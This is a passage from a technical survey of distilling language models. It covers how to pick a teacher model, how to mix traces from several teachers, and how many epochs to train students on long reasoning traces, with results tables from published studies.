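| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.13 | 3.92 | 3.47 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

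QwQ's and R1's answers had almost the same surprisal for the student, so surprisal can't distinguish the two teachers. R1's tokens ranked lower among the student's predictions, which raised its ratio. Phi-4 is an exception because it had a better ratio than GPT-OSS-20B but produced a much worse student.

Across all 11 teachers, the correlation between the ratio and the students' scores averaged 0.86 in absolute value, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone. The formula has no theoretical derivation, and the result depends on the cap. The correlation falls to 0.70 with a cap of 50 and to 0.82 with a cap of 500. Yang and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among several teachers' traces for each problem. All their training text was mathematical.

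### A formula for a teacher that is too strong

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student's quality changes as its teacher improves. They studied logit distillation in pretraining, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of training text. They measured quality by cross-entropy, a model's average surprisal per token on text it has not trained on, so a lower value is better.

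Their formula has four variables:

- L_T is the teacher's cross-entropy.
- N_S is the number of parameters in the student.
- D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on.
- L̃_S is the cross-entropy the student would reach by training on the same amount of text without a teacher.

The student's cross-entropy after distillation is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

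where the other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula matched the measured values to within about 1%.

The first term, L_T, falls as the teacher improves. Everything after the plus sign is the gap between the student and the teacher. This gap grows as the teacher improves, because a better model's probabilities are harder to reproduce. The last factor shrinks when the student has more parameters or more training text. The square bracket changes how fast the gap grows, depending on how the teacher compares with what the student could have learned alone.

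A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Leaving out the square bracket, setting c₀ to 2 and writing K for the last factor gives L_S = L_T + K / L_T².

| Teacher's cross-entropy | Student with K = 4 | Larger or longer-trained student with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.44 | 3.22 |
| 2.5 | 3.14 | 2.82 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.8 | 3.03 | 2.42 |
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 2.39 |
| 1.2 | 3.98 | 2.59 |

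The first student does best with a teacher at 2.0, and any stronger teacher makes it worse. The second improves with stronger teachers until about 1.6. Whether a teacher is too strong therefore depends on the student and the amount of training.

The strongest teacher often doesn't produce the best student, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy, so large and small teachers with equal cross-entropy were equally good. They conclude that the gap lies in how well the two models can learn, which includes both their size and how much data they have had. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler rule, based on experiments with models under 3 billion parameters, that the best teacher's size grows linearly with the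 student's.

These laws may not carry over to fine-tuning on a few thousand traces. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the formula describes pretraining on existing text, where the student matches the teacher's probabilities on passages that neither model wrote. Cross-entropy on web text is also only loosely related to skill in contest mathematics.

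Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, studied a narrower task, sorting financial headlines into 35 classes. They varied the amount of data, the size of the student and whether it trained on reasoning as well as labels, but they used only one teacher, Qwen3-32B, so their scaling laws can't show when a teacher is too strong. They chose Qwen3-32B after finding it about as good at the task as Llama 3.1 405B, so a far larger teacher would probably not have supplied better labels.

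Ghita and colleagues made the students by pruning the teacher (removing some of its parameters) to as little as 16% of its original size. Accuracy on headlines fell predictably as the students shrank, while general knowledge collapsed much earlier. Training on reasoning restored some of that knowledge. To separate the effects of training and pruning, they also distilled the teacher into itself. The training process caused about twice as much loss as the compression, so the students' small size was not the main obstacle on this task.

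### Ministral 3

Mistral, a French AI company, found that the better teacher for the same family of models depended on the stage of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that, in pretraining, a student with 14 billion parameters learned more from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion, than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In later fine-tuning, the students learned more from the stronger Medium model. Mistral used logit distillation in both stages, so the reversal does not come from switching between training on the teacher's probabilities and training on its text.

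The pretraining result looks like a capacity gap, but it may have another cause. Mistral made the student by pruning Mistral Small 3.1, so the student started with parameters taken from that teacher. This may have made Small easier to match, regardless of the teachers' difference in strength.

The teacher's own fine-tuning also mattered, so a developer has to choose a version of the teacher as well as a model. During pretraining, a 3-billion-parameter student learned mathematics and programming better from an instruction-tuned version of Small than from the base version, but its factual knowledge was almost the same with either. During fine-tuning, a version of Medium trained on human preferences was a much better teacher than one without that training, and the advantage remained after the student had its own preference training.

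### Ways to choose a teacher before training

Training a student on every candidate teacher's answers takes a lot of compute. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, one training run for a 7-billion-parameter student took about 56 GPU-hours, and the teacher first had to generate 5,000 long traces. Computing the rank-surprisal ratio for 5,000 traces took less than one GPU-hour, and a sample of 200 traces gave nearly the same ranking of teachers.

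*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to score teachers. A gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the student's parameters, so it gives the direction and size of the change that an answer calls for. A low GRACE score indicates a good teacher, and the score is low when these changes are small and lie in directions that other answers share.

To compute it, they shrink each gradient to a short vector h by random projection, adjust it for the answer's length and split the answers into C groups. The score is

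GRACE = (1/C) Σᵢ Tr(Σ̂₋ᵢ⁻¹ Σᵢ)

Here Σᵢ is the average of hhᵀ over group i. Σ̂₋ᵢ is the same average over all the other groups, after scaling every gradient there to length 1 and adding a small constant for stability. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions, and 90% of the other groups' squared gradient lies along the first and 10% along the second. Ignoring the small constant, a gradient of length 3 contributes 9 / 0.9 = 10 if it lies along the first dimension and 9 / 0.1 = 90 if it lies along the second. The score therefore heavily penalises an answer that pushes the student hard in a direction few other answers share. The student is likely to memorise such an answer without learning anything general.

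Panigrahi and colleagues tested the GRACE score on GSM8K and MATH with 15 teachers, using students of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The score's correlation with the students' results reached 0.86. Choosing the teacher by GRACE rather than by the number of problems it solved improved the students' results by up to 7.4% on GSM8K and about 2% on MATH.

GRACE did less well on long reasoning traces, where its correlation averaged 0.59 in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. They then used several methods to choose two of six teachers, based on 200 traces from each, and trained the students on each method's choices. Students averaged 48.3 with the teachers chosen by rank-surprisal ratio, 45.6 with those chosen by GRACE and 48.7 with the best two teachers.

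That test makes the ratio look more useful than it was. The ratio ranked Qwen-3-30B first for all five students, but Qwen-3-30B also had the highest test score of the six candidates, so a developer who picked the strongest model would have made the same first choice. The ratio improved on test scores mainly in the second choice, where it usually ranked R1 second rather than Qwen-3-235B.

A third method tests whether the student can continue the teacher's reasoning. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) show a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution, sample four continuations from each point and count how many reach the right answer. On the same 1,000 solutions, a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded in 71.0% of attempts, one with 1.7 billion in 85.5% and one with 4 billion in 91.9%. Most of the improvement came on the half of the solutions where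 the smallest student did worst. On that half, success rose from 48.0% for the smallest student to 84.8% for the largest.

This fits the idea that a small student can't make use of some correct solutions. But a larger student can solve more problems without help, so the test mixes general skill with the fit between student and solution. Li and colleagues also picked the hardest half by the smallest student's results. Those results include some bad luck, so part of the later rise would have happened anyway.

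They propose the test as a way to decide whether training a student to match the teacher's probabilities is worthwhile. That training raised the 0.6-billion-parameter student's score on olympiad problems by 4.3 points, made no difference at 4 billion and lowered the score by 1.0 point at 8 billion. A developer could run the same test on solutions from several teachers, but the teacher whose solutions the student finishes most often would not necessarily be the best, because a student that can already finish every solution may have little left to learn from them.

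### Length, family, capacity and style

Trace length explains some of the worst results. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4 wrote by far the shortest traces, averaging fewer than 4,000 tokens, and they were the three worst teachers for four of the five students. Their students also had much less text to learn from. The 5,000 traces from GPT-OSS-120B come to about 13 million tokens, compared with 60 million from R1.

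Among the other eight teachers, whose traces averaged between 8,800 and 13,100 tokens, longer traces did not produce better students. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the student, trace length correlates with the student's score at about −0.4 across those eight, while a lower rank-surprisal ratio still goes with a higher score, with a correlation strength of about 0.8. Eight teachers are too few for a precise estimate, but the ratio clearly reflects more than how short the traces are.

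The evidence on model family is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that chat students did better with teachers from their own family, and Gemma 2 2B learned most from its own instruction-tuned version. In mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored only 23.7 after training on traces from Nemotron-Super, which NVIDIA built from a LLaMA model, compared with 28.2 after training on traces from Qwen-3-4B. Family may matter more in chat because style affects the judges' votes so strongly.

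The best evidence that capacity matters in fine-tuning comes from three Qwen "Thinking" models of the same generation, with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. For the four smaller students, the 4-billion-parameter model was the best teacher and the largest was the worst. For Qwen-3-14B, the 30-billion-parameter model was slightly better than the other two. This roughly fits the idea that larger students can use stronger teachers. Other researchers have found that students of 3 billion parameters or fewer have particular trouble with long traces.

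However, capacity can't explain the results for R1. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are almost the same size, but R1 was the second-best teacher for LLaMA and only about the seventh-best for Qwen. LLaMA was also much weaker in mathematics, so if capacity were the reason, it should have had more trouble than Qwen with a strong teacher.

Unfamiliar style is the best-supported explanation, because the rank-surprisal ratio predicted the students' scores better than any other measure tested. But much of what the ratio measures is the same for every student. When Yang and colleagues computed it with Qwen-3-14B's probabilities for all five students, its correlation with their scores fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. A simple score based on length and the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore" reached 0.65 without using a student. Some teachers seem to write traces that most students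 can learn from. The clearest example is QwQ-32B, whose traces brought each of the five students within 1.2 points of the score it reached with its best teacher.

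## Mixing answers from several teachers

A developer who can't tell which teacher is best can train the student on answers from several. The student may learn methods that no single teacher uses, and one bad choice of teacher does less damage. But mixing adds little once the developer has found a good teacher. With the same amount of data, a student trained on a random mixture does about as well as one trained on the average teacher in it. On mathematics tests, more careful mixing has matched training on the best single teacher or beaten it by up to about two and a half points, sometimes with several times as much training.

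### Four ways to mix

| Method | Intended gain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the answers | More text and more varied solutions | The teachers' styles conflict, and weak teachers dilute strong ones |
| Train on one teacher after another | An easier teacher prepares the student for a harder one | Later training overwrites what the student learned earlier |
| Pick the best answer to each question | The strongest work of every teacher | The rule picks unsuitable answers, and most of the answers go unused |
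| Give each subject its own teacher | Specialist skill in every subject | The subjects interfere with one another, or the specialist is not the best teacher |

A short calculation shows the risk in pooling. Suppose teacher k writes a share πₖ of the answers and gives answer y to question x with probability qₖ(y | x). In the pool as a whole, the probability of that answer is

q(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ qₖ(y | x)

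A student that perfectly imitated the pool would answer like teacher k on a share πₖ of its attempts. If one teacher solves 80% of a set of problems and another solves 60%, a student that perfectly imitated an equal mixture would solve 70%, so it would do better to imitate only the stronger teacher. Pooling helps only if the student is still far from matching either teacher and learns something useful from both.

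The student also has to keep to one style within each answer. Suppose two teachers each supply half of the training answers, and one opens 60% of its traces with "Okay" and the other 2%. After writing "Okay", a perfect imitator would continue in the first teacher's style 97% of the time. A small student may follow such cues less reliably, starting with one teacher's short, direct steps and then drifting into rechecking everything, as the other teacher does.

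### Experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

In an early test of pooling, *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of a chatbot built on LLaMA. One was trained only on ChatGPT's dialogues, and the other on those dialogues plus public data sets from people and other models. The second version had far more training text, but human raters slightly preferred the first. The difference was small enough to be chance, so the extra sources may have had no effect.

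Microsoft trained Orca first on about five million answers from ChatGPT, an easier and cheaper intermediate teacher, and then on about one million from GPT-4. Orca averaged about 42% on a collection of exam questions, while a version trained only on the GPT-4 answers averaged about 37%. Orca was also trained on six times as many examples, so the gain may have come from the extra data rather than the order. Training on all six million answers in random order would have separated the two explanations.

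A student can also learn from a mixture when each answer is labelled with its teacher. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, used about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, roughly 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from GPT-3.5. They added a marker to each prompt to show which model had written the answer. In testing, they always used the GPT-4 marker, so the student could learn from both teachers and still answer like the better one.

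They also gave the GPT-3.5 conversations less weight. With c as the source label, the loss is

L = −Σ w(c) log p(y | x, c)

where w is 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. They derived this from reinforcement learning, but because the reward depends only on the source, the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning with two weights. The weights give the 6,000 GPT-4 conversations about half of the total influence.

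They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 in several ways and had GPT models compare its answers with those of older OpenAI models on three sets of prompts:

| Training on ShareGPT | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8% |
| All conversations pooled | 52.7% |
| Pooled, with less weight on GPT-3.5 | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| Pooled, with source labels | 74.0% |
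| Pooled, with labels and weights | 77.3% |

Simple pooling did much worse than training on the 6,000 GPT-4 conversations alone, although it used more than ten times as much data. Adding source labels to the pool raised the result by 21 points. (The 64.5% for GPT-4 alone seems to be wrong, since the three scores behind it average 67.9%, but correcting it would not change the order of the rows.) When Wang, Cheng and colleagues tested the same student with the GPT-3.5 label instead, it did substantially worse, which confirms that it had learned to tell the sources apart.

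These are only preference votes. The labelled student also trained on far more data than the GPT-4 student, so the comparison can't show whether it would beat a student trained on 70,000 GPT-4 conversations. The result is most useful to a developer with only a few answers from the better teacher and many from a weaker one.

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues mixed seven of their twelve data sets, including some written by people. No single data set was best on every test:

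| Test | Best single data set | Its score | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Flan V2 (human-written instructions) | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics | CoT (human-written worked solutions) | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | CoT | 41.9 | 43.3 |
| TyDi QA | SuperNI (human-written instructions) | 50.2 | 45.6 |
| HumanEval, best of ten attempts | GPT4-Alpaca (answers from GPT-4) | 36.6 | 35.9 |
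| Preference votes | ShareGPT | 70.5 | 56.5 |
| Average | ShareGPT | 42.0 | 45.2 |

The mixture had the best average because it had no severe weakness, though it led on only two of the six tests. The student trained on ShareGPT won 14 percentage points more of the preference votes than the mixture's student. A developer who wants a general assistant could choose the mixture, and one with a single task could do as well with one suitable data set. The mixture had about 490,000 examples, nearly three times as many as ShareGPT, and the data sets differed in their questions as well as their answers. The study is therefore better evidence for broad training data than for using many teachers.

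### Long and short traces for small students

With reasoning models, the question became whether a small student should learn from long traces at all. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared long and short traces on ten students that already followed instructions. The training questions came from the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, wrote the long traces, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers solved and trained each student for two epochs. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

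| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
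| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They found a weaker version when they compared a large teacher (Qwen2.5-72B) with a small one (Qwen2.5-3B). Only the three students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer learned more from the small teacher.

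Some of these differences depend on very few problems. The average weights all five tests equally, but AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, while MATH has 5,000. Of the 32-billion-parameter student's 13.7-point lead, 10.5 points come from solving nine more problems on AIME and nine more on AMC. Its lead on MATH was 2.4 points. The harm to small students is better established, because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 10.7 points lower with long traces on the much larger MATH test.

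Small students seem to copy the style of long traces without being able to use it. The words that training on long traces promoted most in the student's predictions were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". In one example from the study, a student trained on long traces repeated the same thoughts and never stopped. Size is only part of the explanation. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than the general model of the same size, probably because a student already trained in the subject can follow the reasoning and learn from the checking. Base models lost more than instruction-tuned ones.

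Li and colleagues then tried giving small students a little of the harder text. Their method, Mix Distillation, combines 20% long traces with 80% short ones, or 20% large-teacher answers with 80% small-teacher answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5 3B:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long traces | 56.2 | 80.0 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
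| Short traces | 61.0 | 82.0 | 26.4 | 37.5 | 10.0 | 43.4 |
| 20% long, 80% short | 64.7 | 81.4 | 28.6 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 45.9 |
| Large teacher | 57.5 | 80.0 | 25.9 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| Small teacher | 60.3 | 79.5 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 3.3 | 39.4 |
| 20% large, 80% small | 65.8 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 42.5 | 10.0 | 45.8 |

The mixture of long and short traces beat short traces alone by about 2.5 points. Solving three more AMC problems accounts for 1.5 of those points. The gain of 3.7 points on MATH is more convincing because that test is much larger. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters also improved, from 33.1 with short traces to 35.1 with the mixture. Li and colleagues chose the 20% share by trying several shares on the same five tests, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

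After training on the mixture, the student's answers averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 576 after training on short traces and 3,385 after training on long ones. The student still tried alternative approaches but was less likely to get stuck in them.

In the 20% large-teacher mixture, the small teacher was Qwen2.5 3B itself, so 80% of the training text was the student's own writing. The student scored 39.4 after training on its own text alone, 39.7 on the large teacher's alone, and 45.8 on the mixture. This is the clearest case of two sources of answers working better together than either did alone. But Li and colleagues compared the trained students only with one another, not with the same models before training, so their results don't show how much of any gap the students closed or whether the worst training sets made them worse.

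Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that even a model with three billion parameters can learn from long traces, given enough training and a suitable teacher. They trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 3B for ten epochs on 5,000 long traces chosen to suit it. It scored 70.8 on 500 MATH problems, 45.0 on AMC 2023 and 11.7 on AIME 2024, equal to or better than the scores from Mix Distillation. The comparison is rough because the training problems and test settings differed.

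Another way to make the text easier is to create an intermediate teacher. *MiCoTA* (2025) takes a model between the student and the main teacher in size, fine-tunes it on reasoning, and combines its parameters from before and after fine-tuning. The student learns from the combined model's medium-length traces, so every example has a similar length and style.

### One trace for each problem

Yang and colleagues also tested picking the best trace for each problem. Each of their eleven teachers attempted every problem three times, giving 33 traces per problem. The researchers kept the trace with the lowest rank-surprisal ratio, which favours text that is unexpected but plausible for the student, and compared the resulting set with one chosen at random. Both sets had 5,000 traces, as did each single-teacher set.

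| Student | Average over 11 single teachers | Best single teacher | Random mixture | Picked by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 71.5 | 77.4 | 70.2 | 78.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 23.0 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.6 | 52.0 | 45.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.3 | 61.9 | 53.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 28.8 | 34.2 | 27.9 | 34.8 |

Training on the random mixture gave all five students slightly lower scores than training on the average single teacher, and scores 6 to 8 points lower than training on the best one. If variety among teachers were valuable in itself, the mixture should have done better than their average.

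Picking traces by the ratio beat the best single teacher for four of the five students, but the average lead was only 0.6 points. Other selection rules did worse. Training on the traces that a Qwen model rated highest for quality gave worse results than the best single teacher for every student.

Much of the benefit came from finding a good teacher. QwQ-32B supplied between 45% and 77% of the traces selected using the ratio, depending on the student, and it was the best or nearly the best single teacher for every student. Having more than one trace per problem from each teacher also helped. With only one from each, the students averaged 50.5, just below the 50.7 they averaged with their best single teachers.

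Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven teachers, leaving out QwQ and three others. Qwen-3-14B then scored 76.8 when trained on traces picked by the ratio, compared with 77.2 when trained on traces from the best single teacher among the seven. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 50.0, compared with 52.0. Picking a trace for each problem therefore did not make up for losing a teacher that suited most students.

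The best single teacher is a demanding standard, because a developer would have to train the student on every teacher's traces to identify it. Picking the teacher by the ratio raised the average to 51.3, from 50.1 when QwQ taught every student. But it required 165,000 traces, of which the developer would use 5,000 for any one student.

A developer who already has traces from many teachers could use them all. Yang and colleagues pooled one set from each teacher, for a total of 55,000 traces. Compared with training on the picked traces, training on the pool raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score from 28.5 to 41.5 and two other students' scores by about a point or less. Qwen-3-14B fell from 78.6 to 72.7 and Qwen-3-4B from 61.4 to 58.9. LLaMA was the weakest of the five students in mathematics and probably needed more examples of any kind. Yang and colleagues did not train it on 55,000 traces from a single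 teacher, so its gain is not evidence that having many teachers helped.

The choice between teachers can also happen within a trace. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) has several teachers build a solution together, keeping four partial versions after each step. It compares this with having GPT-5 mini combine the teachers' finished traces into one. Both approaches could join one teacher's good start to another's good ending, but a combined trace may switch style.

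### A different teacher for each subject

Assigning subjects to different teachers avoids conflicting answers to the same question, but it makes sense only if different teachers are best in different subjects. In the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ-32B was the best of three teachers in mathematics, programming and science, so dividing the subjects among the teachers would have lowered the quality of the data.

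A teacher's specialism can also be a poor guide to its abilities. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) used three specialist teachers of 1.5 billion parameters to train a student of the same size:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MBPP (programming) | LiveCodeBench subset | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.2 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 39.9 |
| Mathematics teacher | 56.5 | 60.4 | 66.8 | 60.5 |
| Programming teacher | 42.1 | 62.0 | 73.5 | 41.6 |
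| Logic teacher | 46.2 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 61.8 |

The mathematics teacher is clearly the best on AIME, but the logic teacher scores slightly higher than the programming teacher on one of the programming tests. Every specialist teacher also beats the untrained student outside its own subject. Because the teachers' abilities overlap, a developer should test each one on every subject before assigning subjects to them.

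*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) judges a student with several specialist teachers by comparing the student's gain on each test with the largest gain of any teacher on that test. In the table above, the standard would be the mathematics teacher's 27.3-point lead over the untrained student on AIME and the logic teacher's 23.2-point lead on the LiveCodeBench subset. This is stricter than comparing the student with the teachers' average, and it shows whether adding one subject has reduced the student's skill in another.

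The developer can also combine the specialists without further training, if all of them started from the same model. Let θ₀ be the parameters of that starting model and θₖ those of specialist k. The merged model has parameters

θ = θ₀ + Σₖ cₖ (θₖ − θ₀)

where cₖ sets how much of each specialist's change to include. With K specialists and every cₖ equal to 1/K, this is simply the average of their parameters.

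### Merging students instead of answers

Averaging parameters can also combine teachers that answer the same questions. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*, made four copies of a student and trained each on a different teacher's traces for 50 steps. They averaged the copies' parameters, made four new copies of the result and repeated the process five times. They hoped that changes common to all the teachers would survive the averaging while each teacher's quirks would partly cancel out.

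Shen, Qin and colleagues used QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models as teachers for three other Qwen3 models, which could already reason well. They took 200 problems from each of two collections, BOBA and s1, and trained the students on each set separately. The scores are averages over AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Student and problems | Before training | Best single teacher | All traces pooled | Merged students |
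|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BOBA | 71.5 | 71.9 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| 8B, s1 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| 14B, BOBA | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| 14B, s1 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| 30B, BOBA | 75.8 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| 30B, s1 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 79.2 |

Pooling beat the best single teacher for the 8-billion-parameter student but lost to it for the two larger students, even though the pool had four times as many traces. Merging won in all six cases, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, which is the strongest evidence that several teachers can do better than one well-chosen teacher.

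However, the comparison favours merging, which used four times as much training. Each of the four merged copies trained for 250 steps, the same number as each single-teacher or pooled student. Averaging copies of a model can also improve it regardless of who wrote the training text. The main comparison has no student made by averaging four copies trained on the same teacher's traces, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having different teachers.

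The differences are also small for a test of 60 problems, where two points equal 1.2 problems. Shen, Qin and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, but they reported the best of five checkpoints for every method. They also gave two scores for the 30-billion-parameter student before training, 75.8 in the main results and 77.1 in the appendix. That 1.3-point difference is almost as large as some of merging's leads.

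Merging seemed to protect the student from an unsuitable teacher. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces alone lowered all three students' scores by 2.5 to 7.5 points. Yet removing R1 from the four merged teachers also lowered scores on the BOBA problems, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Those drops are too small to show that R1 contributed anything useful, but its traces clearly did far less harm in the merge than alone.

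Merged students also kept more of their other abilities. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the 30-billion-parameter student fell from 83.8 to 80.4 after training on its best single teacher's BOBA traces, but only to 83.5 after merging. A developer might accept the extra training for that reason, even if the gain in mathematics is smaller than reported.

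## How many times to repeat the same training data

Training a student several times on the same long reasoning traces usually helps a lot, with most of the benefit arriving within about 5 to 16 epochs. For chat data and ordinary business tasks, two or three epochs are usually enough. Repetition can also make the student respond worse to later training, which test scores may not show.

### Why overfitting seemed likely

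Each pass over the data lowers the training loss, since the student gives a higher probability to tokens it has already seen. After enough passes, it can reproduce the training text almost word for word. Developers check for this by measuring validation loss, which is the same loss on examples kept out of training. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the student is overfitting, which means it is learning these particular texts and not what they have in common.

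New examples carry information that repeated ones do not, so the usual advice was to prefer new text. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) argued for this in pretraining, where text is plentiful, when many developers trained for 10 epochs or more. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and other researchers found that a few passes over a pretraining corpus lower the loss almost as much as new text would, but the value of further passes falls sharply.

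But validation loss is a poor guide to how many problems a student can solve. Suppose a step in a solution can begin with "So" or "Thus", and the held-out traces use each word half the time. A student that gives "So" a probability of 50% and "Thus" 40% has an average loss of 0.80 at that point. If more training moves those probabilities to 95% and 4%, the loss roughly doubles to 1.64, although both words lead to the same answer.

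Real student models show the same split between loss and task performance. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained agents on a teacher's runs. Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 training runs, but the checkpoint that completed the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), one model's average surprisal on test solutions reached about 2.8 per token after 20 epochs, but the model still answered more than 70% of the test questions correctly.

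### Epoch counts in known recipes

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, validation loss began to rise after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, but human ratings kept improving, so OpenAI trained for 16 epochs. Meta trained LIMA, a 2023 chatbot, for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

| Recipe | Training examples | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | about 13,000 | 16 |
| Alpaca, 2023 | 52,000 | 3 |
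| Vicuna, 2023 | about 70,000 | 3 |
| LIMA, 2023 | 1,000 | 15 |
| s1, 2025 | 1,000 | 5 |
| LIMO, 2025 | 817 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | about 800,000 | 2 to 3 |
| *OpenThoughts*, 2025 | under 1,000 | 13 |
| *OpenThoughts*, 2025 | 3,160 or more | 5 |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | over 2 million | 2 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, 8B students, 2026 | 31,600 | 7 |

Developers usually repeat small training sets more times than large ones. In their agent experiments, Raoof and colleagues trained 32-billion-parameter students for seven epochs on sets of up to 10,000 runs and for five epochs on larger sets.

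Few developers have published tests of these choices. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's answers and found that accuracy rose until the fifth epoch and levelled off by the sixth. They think some overfitting helps because of exposure bias. During training the student continues the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own, and one mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports equivalent results from 5 and 10 epochs.

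### Repetition with a fixed number of updates

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares many passes (epochs) over a small dataset with one pass over a large one. The total number of training steps was fixed, with one example per step, so 51,200 steps allowed one epoch on 51,200 examples, 16 epochs on 3,200 or 128 epochs on 400.

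Kopiczko and colleagues trained three base models on long traces from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which covers mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. They dropped traces over 10,000 tokens and made each smaller training set a subset of the next larger one. They started every run from the base model and matched the learning-rate schedule to the run's length. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, with 16 attempts at each AIME problem and 4 at each GPQA question.

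| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 16 epochs on 3,200 examples as after one epoch on 51,200. Nearly all of the gain came in the first 8 epochs, and training for 128 epochs on 400 examples did not hurt performance. Qwen3-4B was less robust to repetition. Its score peaked at 29.1 after 8 epochs and had fallen by more than half by 128 epochs.

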